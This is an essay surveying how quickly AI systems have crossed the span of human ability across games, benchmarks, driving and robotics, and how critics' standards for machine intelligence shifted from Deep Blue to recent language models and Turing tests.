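If the "village idiot" and Einstein are very close in intelligence, machines should make nearly all of their progress towards the best human before they enter the human range. But between the first program and champion level, machines spent all 49 years inside that range in chess, more than 60 per cent of the time in Go, and 77 to 88 per cent in draughts. ImageNet is the exception, where machines spent less than 18 per cent of the time inside the range.

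The games are a poor test of the drawing, though, because they have almost nothing below the human range. No mouse or chimpanzee plays chess. A programmer can enter the rules in an afternoon, and a machine that knows them is already close to a beginner who has just learned them. Recognising objects is different because many animals do it well, and machines took a long time to reach the human range at all. Grace warned in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015) that chess, Go, poker and backgammon might all be exceptions of the same kind. She also thought that the clearest cases of machines crossing the human range quickly were in easy or narrow tasks such as arithmetic.

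A machine that crosses the human range slowly can still seem to its users to improve suddenly. A model on the technology blog Freedom to Tinker assumes that the human error rate on a task stays fixed while the machine's falls exponentially. People keep doing the task themselves while they are more accurate, so they gain nothing from the machine's improvement during that time. If people make errors 5 per cent of the time and the machine's error rate halves every year, using the machine removes half of the errors one year after it draws level with people, and seven-eighths after three years. Most of the benefit therefore comes in a short period after a long one with no benefit, however many years the machine spent inside the human range.

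### Crossings since large language models

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs trained on huge amounts of text. Their recent crossings have taken much less time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests on which researchers had also scored human experts, and finds that machines have repeatedly gone from well below the expert level to at or above it in one to two years. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65 per cent, or 74 per cent if one ignores mistakes they later recognised. The best model scored 39 per cent in late 2023, and OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7 per cent in December 2024.

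At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students from each country, two DeepMind systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024, enough for silver. Experts had to translate the problems into formal notation for them, and the systems took days. In 2025 DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, enough for gold, working from the ordinary text within the students' time limit. The one-year rise from silver to gold took place near the top of an already select group, and it still fell short of the best students, who scored 42 in 2025.

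Competitive programming has a rating system much like that of chess. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) estimates that DeepMind's program would be rated about 1238 on the contest site Codeforces, close to the median competitor. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives its general-purpose model GPT-4o, released in May 2024, a rating of 808, and o3, announced that December, 2724. That is a gain of 1,916 points in seven months, which took chess programs about 45 years at their average pace. AlphaCode is a better starting point than GPT-4o, however, because it had done better two years earlier by generating enormous numbers of candidate programs and filtering them. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems of the university world finals, while the best student team solved eleven. Counting from AlphaCode,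 machines took about three and a half years to go from the median competitor to the best.

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reports that its human test-takers averaged 60 per cent. The best machine scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025 and 72.9 per cent in early February 2026. Machines overtook the average test-taker within nine months, but people had collectively solved essentially every puzzle, so a strong human solver could still have been ahead.

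AI has improved more slowly at forecasting. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares models with the public and with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. *How Well Can Large Language Models Predict the Future?* (2025) reports scores of 0.131 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. Models had therefore improved by 0.030 in two years and were still 0.020 behind the superforecasters. Many had by then passed the median member of the public, who a year earlier had ranked second only to the superforecasters. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, give or take about a year.

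Researchers have compared AI's persuasiveness with that of both ordinary people and experts. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade Humans on Political Issues* (2023), Bai and colleagues found that messages written by GPT-3 changed readers' views on policy about as much as messages written by ordinary people. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The gap of a little over three years between the studies is only a rough estimate of how long AI took to go from matching ordinary people to surpassing experts, since the tasks differed and a model might have beaten the champions earlier if someone had tested it.

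### Averages over many tasks

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* is the most direct attempt to work out when AI passed different human levels across many tasks at once. It builds on a method that uses overlapping test results to place AI models and tests on a single scale, much as Thurstone linked children of different ages through shared questions. The researchers added groups of people to the scale as if they were models. They used 30 tests, mostly technical and scientific.

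| Human group | Score on the scale | When the trend in the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Educated person from another field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Expert in the field | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

Machines took 29 months to go from the level of the average person to that of the expert, and if the trend holds, they will need another 29 to reach the top performer. These figures come from fitting a straight line, so the even pace is partly an assumption. The scale also puts the top performer as far above the expert as the expert is above the average person, which is evidence against treating "human level" as a single point.

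Most of these human groups are based on only two to four scores. The top performers include the best player of a geography game and a three-time olympiad gold medallist who scored 90 per cent on a set of school competition problems. The researchers had also removed eight tests that people find easy and machines find hard. When they put these back, the average person ranked above the experts, because ordinary people had mostly taken the easy tests and experts had mostly taken the hard ones.

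AI may reach the level of top performers in mathematics before the projected date. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, commissioned to test AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest in which eight teams, made up of about forty strong mathematics students and specialists, had four and a half hours to work on 23 of the problems. OpenAI's o4-mini did better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined, who solved 35 per cent of the problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of the collection in September 2026.

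*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaced the lab's single scale with four, and models reached the human levels at different times on different scales. At the end of August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge. In long practical tasks on a computer, they were just reaching the level of an educated person from outside the field. In abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts, whose level they would reach in spring 2027 if the trend continued. These dates are uncertain because the researchers had scores for only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test-taker and test, and needed extra assumptions to get a single answer. Even with these assumptions, four of their ten runs placed the human groups differently, with models still below the average person on puzzles and about to pass everyone on practical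 tasks.

A third analysis from the lab, *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions*, starts at a lower human level. It uses test questions rated for difficulty on each of 18 abilities, and places good students aged 13 and 14 on the same scales using their answers to an international school test. Language models passed these students between mid-2023 and mid-2024, and in 2024–25 reached the level of questions that require graduate study. A student needs about ten years to make the same progress. The analysis can't show how far the models were from the best humans, because its hardest questions were at graduate level. It also used only text questions.

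### Slow and unfinished crossings

METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, compares rates of progress across fields in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, this length was doubling every two to six months. For Tesla's self-driving software, METR used the distance driven between failures, which doubled about every 20 months. An improvement that takes one year at a four-month doubling time takes five years at that pace. Models were improving at operating a computer by looking at the screen about as fast as at programming, but the tasks they could complete were 40 to 100 times shorter.

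In a 2007 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, six driverless vehicles completed a course through mock city streets, roughly the standard of a cautious learner. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the driverless taxi company Waymo, found that its cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injuries than human drivers did. Even if the company's figures are right, machines took well over a decade to pass the average driver, and they have done so only in the mapped areas where the service operates. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it is little evidence that the cars match the best drivers.

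Machines are further behind at handling objects. Japanese engineers built a full-size walking robot with gripping hands in 1972, but it took about 45 seconds per step. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 figure that robots succeed at 12 per cent of real household tasks. Most adults, including many who would score badly on any intelligence test, can do nearly all of them. It isn't clear that robots have entered the human range here at all, though a robot that learns one task in a factory can outperform any worker at it.

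AI's research ability is hard to place in the human range because the result depends on how long the task lasts. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison, using models from 2024, in which AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours for a machine-learning problem. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. More recent models can work for much longer, and Kirgis and colleagues tested two of them in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (2026). They gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both of the results they judged. The test covered only two cases, and nobody gave the same questions to a first-year student or a second team of experts, so it doesn't show where in the human range the agents fell.

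### Narrow range or faster-growing inputs

Machines may have crossed some human ranges quickly in recent years because those ranges are narrow, or because developers were adding computing power, data and money much faster than before. We can roughly separate these explanations by measuring how much computing power grew during each crossing, instead of how many years it took.

Sevilla and Roldán estimate in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that the computation used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year. AI took 29 months to go from average person to expert on the policy lab's scale. At the estimated rate, training computation grew 29- to 49-fold in that time, or about five doublings. Five doublings would have taken ten years when computers improved at the traditional pace of one doubling every two years.

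For comparison, chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to champion, or about 24 doublings at one every two years. AI Impacts quotes ratings of 1500 for an average player and 2200 for a professional. That 700-point gap is about a third of the 2,102 points that programs gained over the 49 years. At an even pace, they would cross it in about 16 years, or eight doublings.

| | Years from average to expert | Doublings of computing power |
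|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 16 | about 8 |
| Technical tests | 2.4 | about 5 |

The recent crossing was nearly seven times as fast in years, but only 1.6 times as fast in doublings of computing power. Most of the speed-up in this comparison therefore comes from faster-growing inputs, and hardly any of it has to be explained by a narrower human range. The comparison is imperfect because chess programs used computing power while playing, whereas language models used it mostly while training. Chess programs also improved at an uneven pace.

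Better methods also contribute. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50 per cent of the gains in computer chess to computing power and the rest to better programs. If that share holds for the whole crossing, 24 doublings of computing power added about 630 to 1,050 points, or 26 to 43 points per doubling, close to the 30 to 60 that Grace gives. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Over 29 months this has the same effect as another twelvefold increase in computation, so effective computation grew roughly 350- to 600-fold in total.

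Grace suggested in 2015 that general AI might gain more from each doubling of computing power than chess programs did. Brain size varies by about 10 per cent from person to person, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations. With a correlation of about a third between brain size and intelligence, doubling brain size would add roughly two standard deviations of intelligence, which she converts to about 300 Elo points. At that rate a machine would cross the whole range from 800 to 2800 Elo in about seven doublings, while chess programs gaining 30 to 60 points per doubling would need 33 to 67 without better methods. She calls the calculation very rough, and it assumes that a pattern among normal brains would hold for one twice the usual size. If it is even partly right, some designs of machine need a smaller increase in computing power than others to cross the same human range.

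Training computation grew so quickly mainly because companies spent more each year, and spending can't keep growing several times faster than the economy. If growth in computation slows before machines reach the best human level at some task, the rest of the human range could take much longer to cross than the first part did.

### The GPT series as a test of the forecast

We can test the forecast itself on OpenAI's GPT models, because the company built successive versions of a broadly similar design. One possible starting point at a low human level is GPT-3.5, from 2022. Henshall (2024) reports in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* that it scored 213 out of 400 on the American bar examination for lawyers, which put it in the bottom tenth of test takers. GPT-4 followed within months and scored 298, which put it in the top tenth. This looks like the overnight jump forecast in the drawing.

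GPT-4's reported percentile is probably too high. Eric Martínez, in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), points out that it seems to be based on a February sitting, which many people take after failing in July. He puts GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 48th of those who passed. GPT models had gone from the level of the weakest candidates to that of an ordinary new lawyer, and law graduates are already a select group.

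MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, starts from a lower human level. The policy lab lists a score of 34.5 per cent for people recruited online and an estimated 89.8 per cent for experts in each subject. GPT-3 scored about 44 per cent in 2020, above the people recruited online. Four years later, in September 2024, o1-preview became the first OpenAI model to pass the experts.

On the policy lab's first scale, models took more than two years to go from average person to expert, far longer than the one-day step from an average person to Einstein in Alexander's illustration. In the lab's later analysis, human experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles nearly four years after GPT-3.5. Yudkowsky had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2023 interview that GPT-4 was staying near the human level for longer than he had pictured.

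Whether a few years is fast depends on the starting point. GPT-2, released in February 2019, wrote coherent paragraphs but could do little else reliably. GPT-3.5 came less than four years later, so if GPT-2 stands in for the chimpanzee, machines spent a similar amount of time below the human range and inside it. But researchers had been writing programs that handle language since the 1950s. Counting from ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, machines took 56 years to reach the level of the average person and less than three more to reach the expert's, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's drawing.

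Computing power gives a less lopsided comparison because it grew much faster in the later years. Epoch AI's estimates put the training computation of GPT-3.5 at more than a thousand times that of GPT-2, or about ten doublings, compared with about five from average person to expert. By this count, the upper half of the human range is about half as wide as the gap between GPT-2 and an average person. No one knows how many doublings separate GPT-2 from a chimpanzee, or whether the two can be compared this way, since GPT-2 could write an essay but couldn't do physical tasks.

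## How judgements of machines changed as they passed each human level

AI researchers have long complained about the AI effect, in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The best-known wording of the complaint is from Pamela McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, first published in 1979. As Daring Fireball (2016) quotes her, whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" replied, "That's not thinking". The roboticist Rodney Brooks included himself among the people who react this way. He told *Wired* in 2002 that a piece of intelligence loses its magic once researchers figure it out, and that "we" then call it just a computation.

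The shortest version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", appears in Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which credits it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler says in *CV*, a page on his website, that his actual words in about 1970 were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The two men had been friends since their first week at Stanford, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lawrence G. "Larry" Tesler* (2013), so Hofstadter may have been recalling a conversation.

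Hofstadter's wording could describe a field that stops counting solved problems as its own, as when route planning becomes an ordinary feature of maps. Tesler's wording is a criticism of people, many of whom, he explains, define humanity partly by its intelligence and so conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence. The text around Hofstadter's version fits Tesler's better, because it describes people who stop regarding a mental function as part of "real thinking" once someone has programmed it.

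None of these remarks shows that any particular critic changed position. We would need the same person's words from before and after a machine succeeded to show that.

### Chess

The best example is Hofstadter himself. In the book that made Tesler's remark famous, he predicted that no chess program would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought any program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

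In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won the first game against Kasparov but lost the match. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Spokesman-Review, quotes Hofstadter's reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said a program could bypass deep thinking, just as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. In 1979 he had considered chess a creative activity comparable to composing music, but he now ranked it below music and literature, which he said require a soul.

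This comes close to moving the goalposts, except that Hofstadter dropped his criterion fifteen months before Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov, because a decade of progress in computer chess had already persuaded him. He openly admitted that he had changed his mind.

In 1997 he watched an audience mistake a piece by EMI, a composing program written by David Cope, for genuine Bach. As with chess, he considered lowering his opinion of music before raising his opinion of the program. He told the New York Times that if music consists mostly of recombined fragments, it is much less than he had ever thought.

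Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, defended Hofstadter after the 1996 match. In his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis calls the chess prediction "thoroughly disproved", since Deep Blue couldn't answer "What is checkmate?". But he thinks Hofstadter was "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak. Davis added that this point would stand even if the next program overcame such tactics. The next version of Deep Blue won a year later, which might have counted against his view if he hadn't already ruled that out.

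Hofstadter also seems to have judged AI throughout by what it reveals about the human mind. He had gone into the field to understand the mind, and distanced himself from it almost as soon as he joined. In a later magazine profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he asks what Deep Blue's victory reveals about how people play chess and answers that it reveals nothing, so by this standard no amount of winning could have made Deep Blue interesting.

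Kasparov changed his mind about chess computers more than once. Scientific American (1990) recounts that in January 1988 he answered "No way" when asked whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later, the program Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in California. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov traces his first glimpse of artificial intelligence to a surprising pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue in 1996, "a wonderful and extremely human move". His opinion of the machine had fallen by 2010, when a $50 program could crush most grandmasters. In The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he wrote that computer superiority had always been "just a matter of time", and compared Deep Blue's intelligence to that of a programmable alarm clock.

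Some AI researchers resisted the discounting. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that a year earlier he had told his students computers wouldn't challenge the best humans for many years. He notes that many people were "rushing to assure us" that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent. He agrees with that conclusion but rejects the usual argument for it. He uses the comparison with flight in the opposite way from Hofstadter, arguing that an aeroplane does fly even though it doesn't flap its wings.

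IBM itself played down the win. In its published answers to common questions, it gave a short "no" when asked whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. Taylor (1997), an AI researcher, calls this ridiculous in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, because few problems since the fifties had been as closely identified with AI as chess. He asks people not to take the victory away from the field.

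### Conversation

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Turing treated passing as sufficient but not necessary, since a machine might think very differently from a person and so fail. He said this objection needn't trouble anyone if a machine could pass.

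Turing also made two forecasts for the end of the century. He predicted that after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70 per cent of the time. He also predicted that people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, which The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* discusses. The second forecast hadn't come true by 1996. In the New York Times report on Deep Blue, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon says he would call what it does thinking, and the philosopher John Searle's response is "Baloney".

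Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, have run the Turing test in several forms. In their first two studies, an interrogator talked to one partner, either a person or a machine. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) used a public website, and *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) was a randomised experiment.

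Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, returned to Turing's three-party design. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human, so a machine indistinguishable from people would be chosen half the time. Jones and Bergen preregistered the study, ran it on two separate groups of participants, and told GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 to adopt a humanlike persona.

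| Conversation partner | Judged human, 2023 | Judged human, 2024 | Judged human, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 50% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 49.7% (best prompt) | 54% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, no persona | not tested | not tested | 21% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | not tested | not tested | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 73% |
| People | 66% | 67% | 27% against GPT-4.5 |

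In a Turing test, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person nearly three times out of four when it was prompted to adopt a persona, but only 36 per cent of the time when it wasn't. GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA, a program from 1966, so the test measures something besides general ability. Interrogators in a 2023 study relied mostly on style and on social and emotional traits, and the researchers concluded that intelligence in a narrow sense isn't enough to pass.

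Critics of such results have asked for a harder conversation, and rarely for a machine that can pass as a more impressive person. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the machine for a person. Participants needed more than five minutes to decide, which Temtsin thinks may explain the earlier positive results. But Temtsin tested GPT-4 and published two months before the GPT-4.5 result, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4.5 would pass in a longer conversation.

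The demand for more time predates GPT-4.5's pass. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules give each of three judges two hours with every candidate, and someone who insists on those rules today is applying a standard more than twenty years old.

The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in April 2025 that passing the test hardly mattered. He too had said so in advance. In 2014, after a chatbot posing as a teenager fooled a third of its judges, he argued in the *New Yorker* that the test was too easy to game. He proposed testing instead whether a program could watch any television show or video and answer questions about it.

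### What language models could not do

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and people soon began to publish examples of things such models couldn't do. Because these claims have dates and the models improved quickly, we can often compare statements the same person made only a year or two apart.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text. That forecast was already wrong when they presented the paper in July, because OpenAI had by then described GPT-3, another such model, which could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Bender has continued to deny that language models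 understand anything, which is consistent with her main argument because it didn't depend on whether they could do arithmetic.

In early 2020, Marcus gave GPT-2 a problem in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three more join, and it answered "seventeen". That August he and Davis, who defended Hofstadter's chess prediction, reported that GPT-3 had given good answers to 71 of 157 such questions. They concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. In 2022 Alexander tried the published failures on a newer version and found that it handled most of them. Marcus replied that his argument had never rested on particular mistakes, because a company can fix those one at a time without fixing the underlying weakness. His reply is hard to test with any fixed list of questions, though he later offered terms for bets.

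Those terms became more demanding. In 2022 he challenged Elon Musk to bet on five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. A 2024 bet with Brundage, the reviewer of Bostrom's book, added Pulitzer-quality books and Nobel-quality discoveries. He had gone from comparing machines with a child counting frogs to comparing them with the best people in the world. But the lists were about general intelligence, while the frog problem was about common sense, so the later standard didn't directly replace the earlier one. Both lists also include understanding a film, which is close to what he asked for in 2014.

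In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, because he thought no text explains this. Within about a year, ChatGPT could say what happens to the object. In March 2023, after GPT-4 had solved his puzzle about a row of gears, LeCun set a harder one with seven gears in a ring, which can't turn. He changed his examples but kept his general view that text contains too little information to produce human-level intelligence.

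Hofstadter went further in revising his opinion. In June 2022 he published nonsense questions in *The Economist* that had tripped up GPT-3. One asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had crossed Egypt for the second time, and the model gave a date in October 2016. He called such answers "cluelessly clueless". A year later, he told an interviewer that AI might soon be as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches, and that he thought about it every day with terror. He still disliked what the models wrote, and that July he harshly criticized in *The Atlantic* an essay that GPT-4 had written in his voice.

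The economist Bryan Caplan made the clearest concession. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT a D on one of his midterms. He then bet Barnett, who had argued that people learn at similar rates, that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Caplan wrote that enthusiasts had cried wolf about AI for decades but that GPT-4 was the wolf, and he didn't look for a harder exam or argue that economics exams had never required thought.

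François Chollet, who designed the first version of the ARC grid puzzles, wrote in 2019 that existing machine learning couldn't meaningfully approach them. When OpenAI's o3 scored up to 87.5 per cent on them in December 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough. But he said o3 wasn't generally intelligent because it still failed some very easy puzzles, and that a harder version of ARC was on its way.

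These cases are probably not typical of all sceptics. People tend to seek out predictions that failed spectacularly and pay less attention to sceptics whose forecasts have held so far.

### Reactions at each level

If observers compare machines with more capable people as the machines improve, we would expect them to dismiss a machine at the lowest human level as a toy, compare an average-level machine with experts, and compare an expert-level machine with the best human or with all of humanity.

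Some early reactions fit this pattern. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked AI by pointing out that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a celebrated chess program. Two years later, the program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus. He insisted that he had only described the programs of the time and had never said computers couldn't play chess. The frog problem is a similar comparison with a child.

But machines at or below the lowest human level have also inspired awe. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a simple image-recognising machine, to lead to one that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse.

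There is little evidence that standards shifted when machines passed the average human level. Martínez's comparison of GPT-4 with people who had passed the bar examination looks like such a shift, but he was correcting a flawed percentile and didn't argue that only experts should count. The critics of the Turing test asked for longer conversations with ordinary people, which changed the test's conditions but not the human level.

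The pattern fits best at the expert level in chess. Once Deep Thought could beat grandmasters, people turned their attention to the world champion. After Kasparov's victory in 1996, the New York Times described the general mood as relief that people were still the smartest entities on the planet. But the chess master David Levy kept testing programs against himself instead of moving on to a stronger player. In 1968 he bet that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet, admitted that his opponent in 1978 had been far stronger than he had thought possible, and kept offering to play until Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989.

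Once a program had passed the best human, critics could no longer name a stronger player, and they switched to another activity. A columnist for the Denver paper Westword called Deep Blue "a glorified washer-dryer" and gave going out for a hot fudge sundae as an example of real thought. Searle had already asked whether the computer worried that its wife was bored. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan's contribution to Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997), a set of articles in a computing journal, is titled "Still No Match for the Human Brain".

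Other observers overstated the result. Time described the first game in 1996 as "species-defining", although Kasparov went on to win the match. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argues in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* that Deep Blue's 1997 win defeated people's conception of themselves as essentially the wise species. An essay in the Washington Examiner states that computers don't think but "simply calculate", yet expresses alarm at Deep Blue's style because "Machines are not supposed to play this way."

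Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked in 1996 what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested Go. In 1997 the journalist George Johnson wrote in the New York Times that if a computer beat a Go champion, it would be a sign that artificial intelligence was truly becoming as good as the real thing. AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in March 2016, and Johnson's column the next month was headlined "To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army". Here the comparison did change from one champion to many people, but those people were the program's builders, and they got the credit.

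The comparison with all of humanity is easier to find in recent tests. Dan Hendrycks led the creation of MMLU in 2020, when the natural comparisons were untrained people and subject experts. By 2025 the best models scored about 90 per cent on it and it could no longer separate them, so he and his colleagues replaced it with *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. No single person could answer most of them. The researchers warned that a high score on the new test wouldn't by itself show general intelligence, and they had never promised that passing MMLU would be enough.

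### A changing chorus

McCorduck's chorus may have had different members each time. Suppose there are 100 commentators who never change their minds. Thirty would accept ordinary conversation as proof of intelligence, 40 want expert examination results, and 30 want consciousness. Before machines can converse, all 100 object, and the obvious objection is that machines can't hold a conversation. Once machines can converse, 70 still object, most of them because of the examinations. When machines pass those too, the remaining 30 talk only about consciousness. A newspaper reader would see the standard rise twice, even though no commentator had changed theirs.

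Real critics do differ in this way. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal the brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Searle published his best-known argument against machine understanding in 1980 and gave much the same answer about Deep Blue sixteen years later. *No Ghost in the Machine*, in The American Scholar, acknowledges that computers keep performing feats that look like thinking while critics keep denying that they think. It sides with the critics, arguing that a computer can do whatever people know how to order it to do, so each new feat demonstrates human progress in giving orders. These critics aren't moving their standards, though machines can't meet such standards by performing better.

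In *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, the sociologist Harry Collins suggests that AI's critics are so varied because ambitious AI researchers claim to explain how people think, which invites criticism from anyone with a view of human nature. Gravitational-wave research, by contrast, attracts narrow technical criticism. A poet and a logician may both reject an AI program for unrelated reasons.

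The same disagreement can make a single machine look nearly finished or hopeless. In the 1980s, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books assessed Japan's plan to build intelligent computers in a decade. The reviewer wrote that not much remained to be done by the standards Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had held twenty-five years earlier, but that the prospects for full success were very dim if words like "judgment" and "understanding" had their usual meanings.

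The apparent shift in standards comes partly from different people speaking at different times, and partly from individuals changing their minds, as Hofstadter and Kasparov did. Searle kept his view, and nobody has followed a large group of commentators for long enough to say whether changing one's mind is more common than keeping the same view. Psychologists have run lab experiments on whether individuals revise their standards, but these can't show what critics in 1960 would have accepted.

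### Definitions loosened

People also lower standards so that a machine will qualify, often after predicting that machines would succeed. Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He expected it to win by being selective, as people are, and admitted in 1996 that he hadn't foreseen how much brute calculation would contribute. He still decided that Deep Blue was thinking, because it combined calculation with some selectivity and differed from people only in the proportions. Hofstadter had also linked great chess to humanlike thought, but when a computer played it largely by calculation, he concluded that chess didn't need thought, rather than accepting a broader kind of thought as Simon did.

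People have also lowered the standard for passing the Turing test. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed by convincing 33 per cent of judges in five-minute conversations. The organisers took their 30 per cent threshold from Turing's forecast for the year 2000, which he never proposed as a pass mark. The program posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which provided an excuse for its poor English and patchy knowledge. In the later San Diego experiments, ELIZA scored only seven or eight percentage points below that threshold.

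Jones and Bergen loosened their standard for passing the two-party test. In 2023 they reported that GPT-4 was judged human 49.7 per cent of the time, short of the 66 per cent for people. A year later it scored 54 per cent against 67 for people, a gap only about three points smaller, and they said it had passed. The second experiment was better controlled, and interrogators did no better than chance at identifying GPT-4. But if the standard is to seem human as often as people do, GPT-4 failed both times. The three-party test avoids this ambiguity because the interrogator must choose between a person and a machine.

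In June 2022 Alexander bet that within three years an image generator would be able to draw several complicated scenes, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key. He claimed victory that September with pictures from Google's Imagen, but he had loosened the terms by replacing the people with robots, because the program wouldn't draw people. He withdrew the claim after readers objected. In 2025 he claimed victory again, with pictures from a newer model that matched the original descriptions.

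In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft applied a loosened standard to intelligence as a whole. They started from a definition that 52 psychologists had signed in 1994, which includes planning and learning from experience, and added a requirement that a machine match or exceed people. They found that GPT-4 planned poorly and couldn't learn from experience after its training ended, but still described it as an early, incomplete version of a generally intelligent system. Calling the system incomplete makes the claim easier to defend, but leaves no clear point at which a machine would fail to qualify.

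## Experiments on why people revise their standards

Hofstadter said that he thought less of chess once computers became good at it, but we can't tell from one person's history which of the possible reasons explains the change. Psychologists have tried to produce similar changes in volunteers by reminding only some of them that machines are improving. Much of this work draws on social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s to explain rivalry between groups. According to the theory, people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to. If their group loses one comparison, they can protect that self-esteem by choosing another, which Tajfel and Turner called *social creativity*. Fans of a losing football team, for example, might insist that their side plays with more style.

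### Valuing what machines lack

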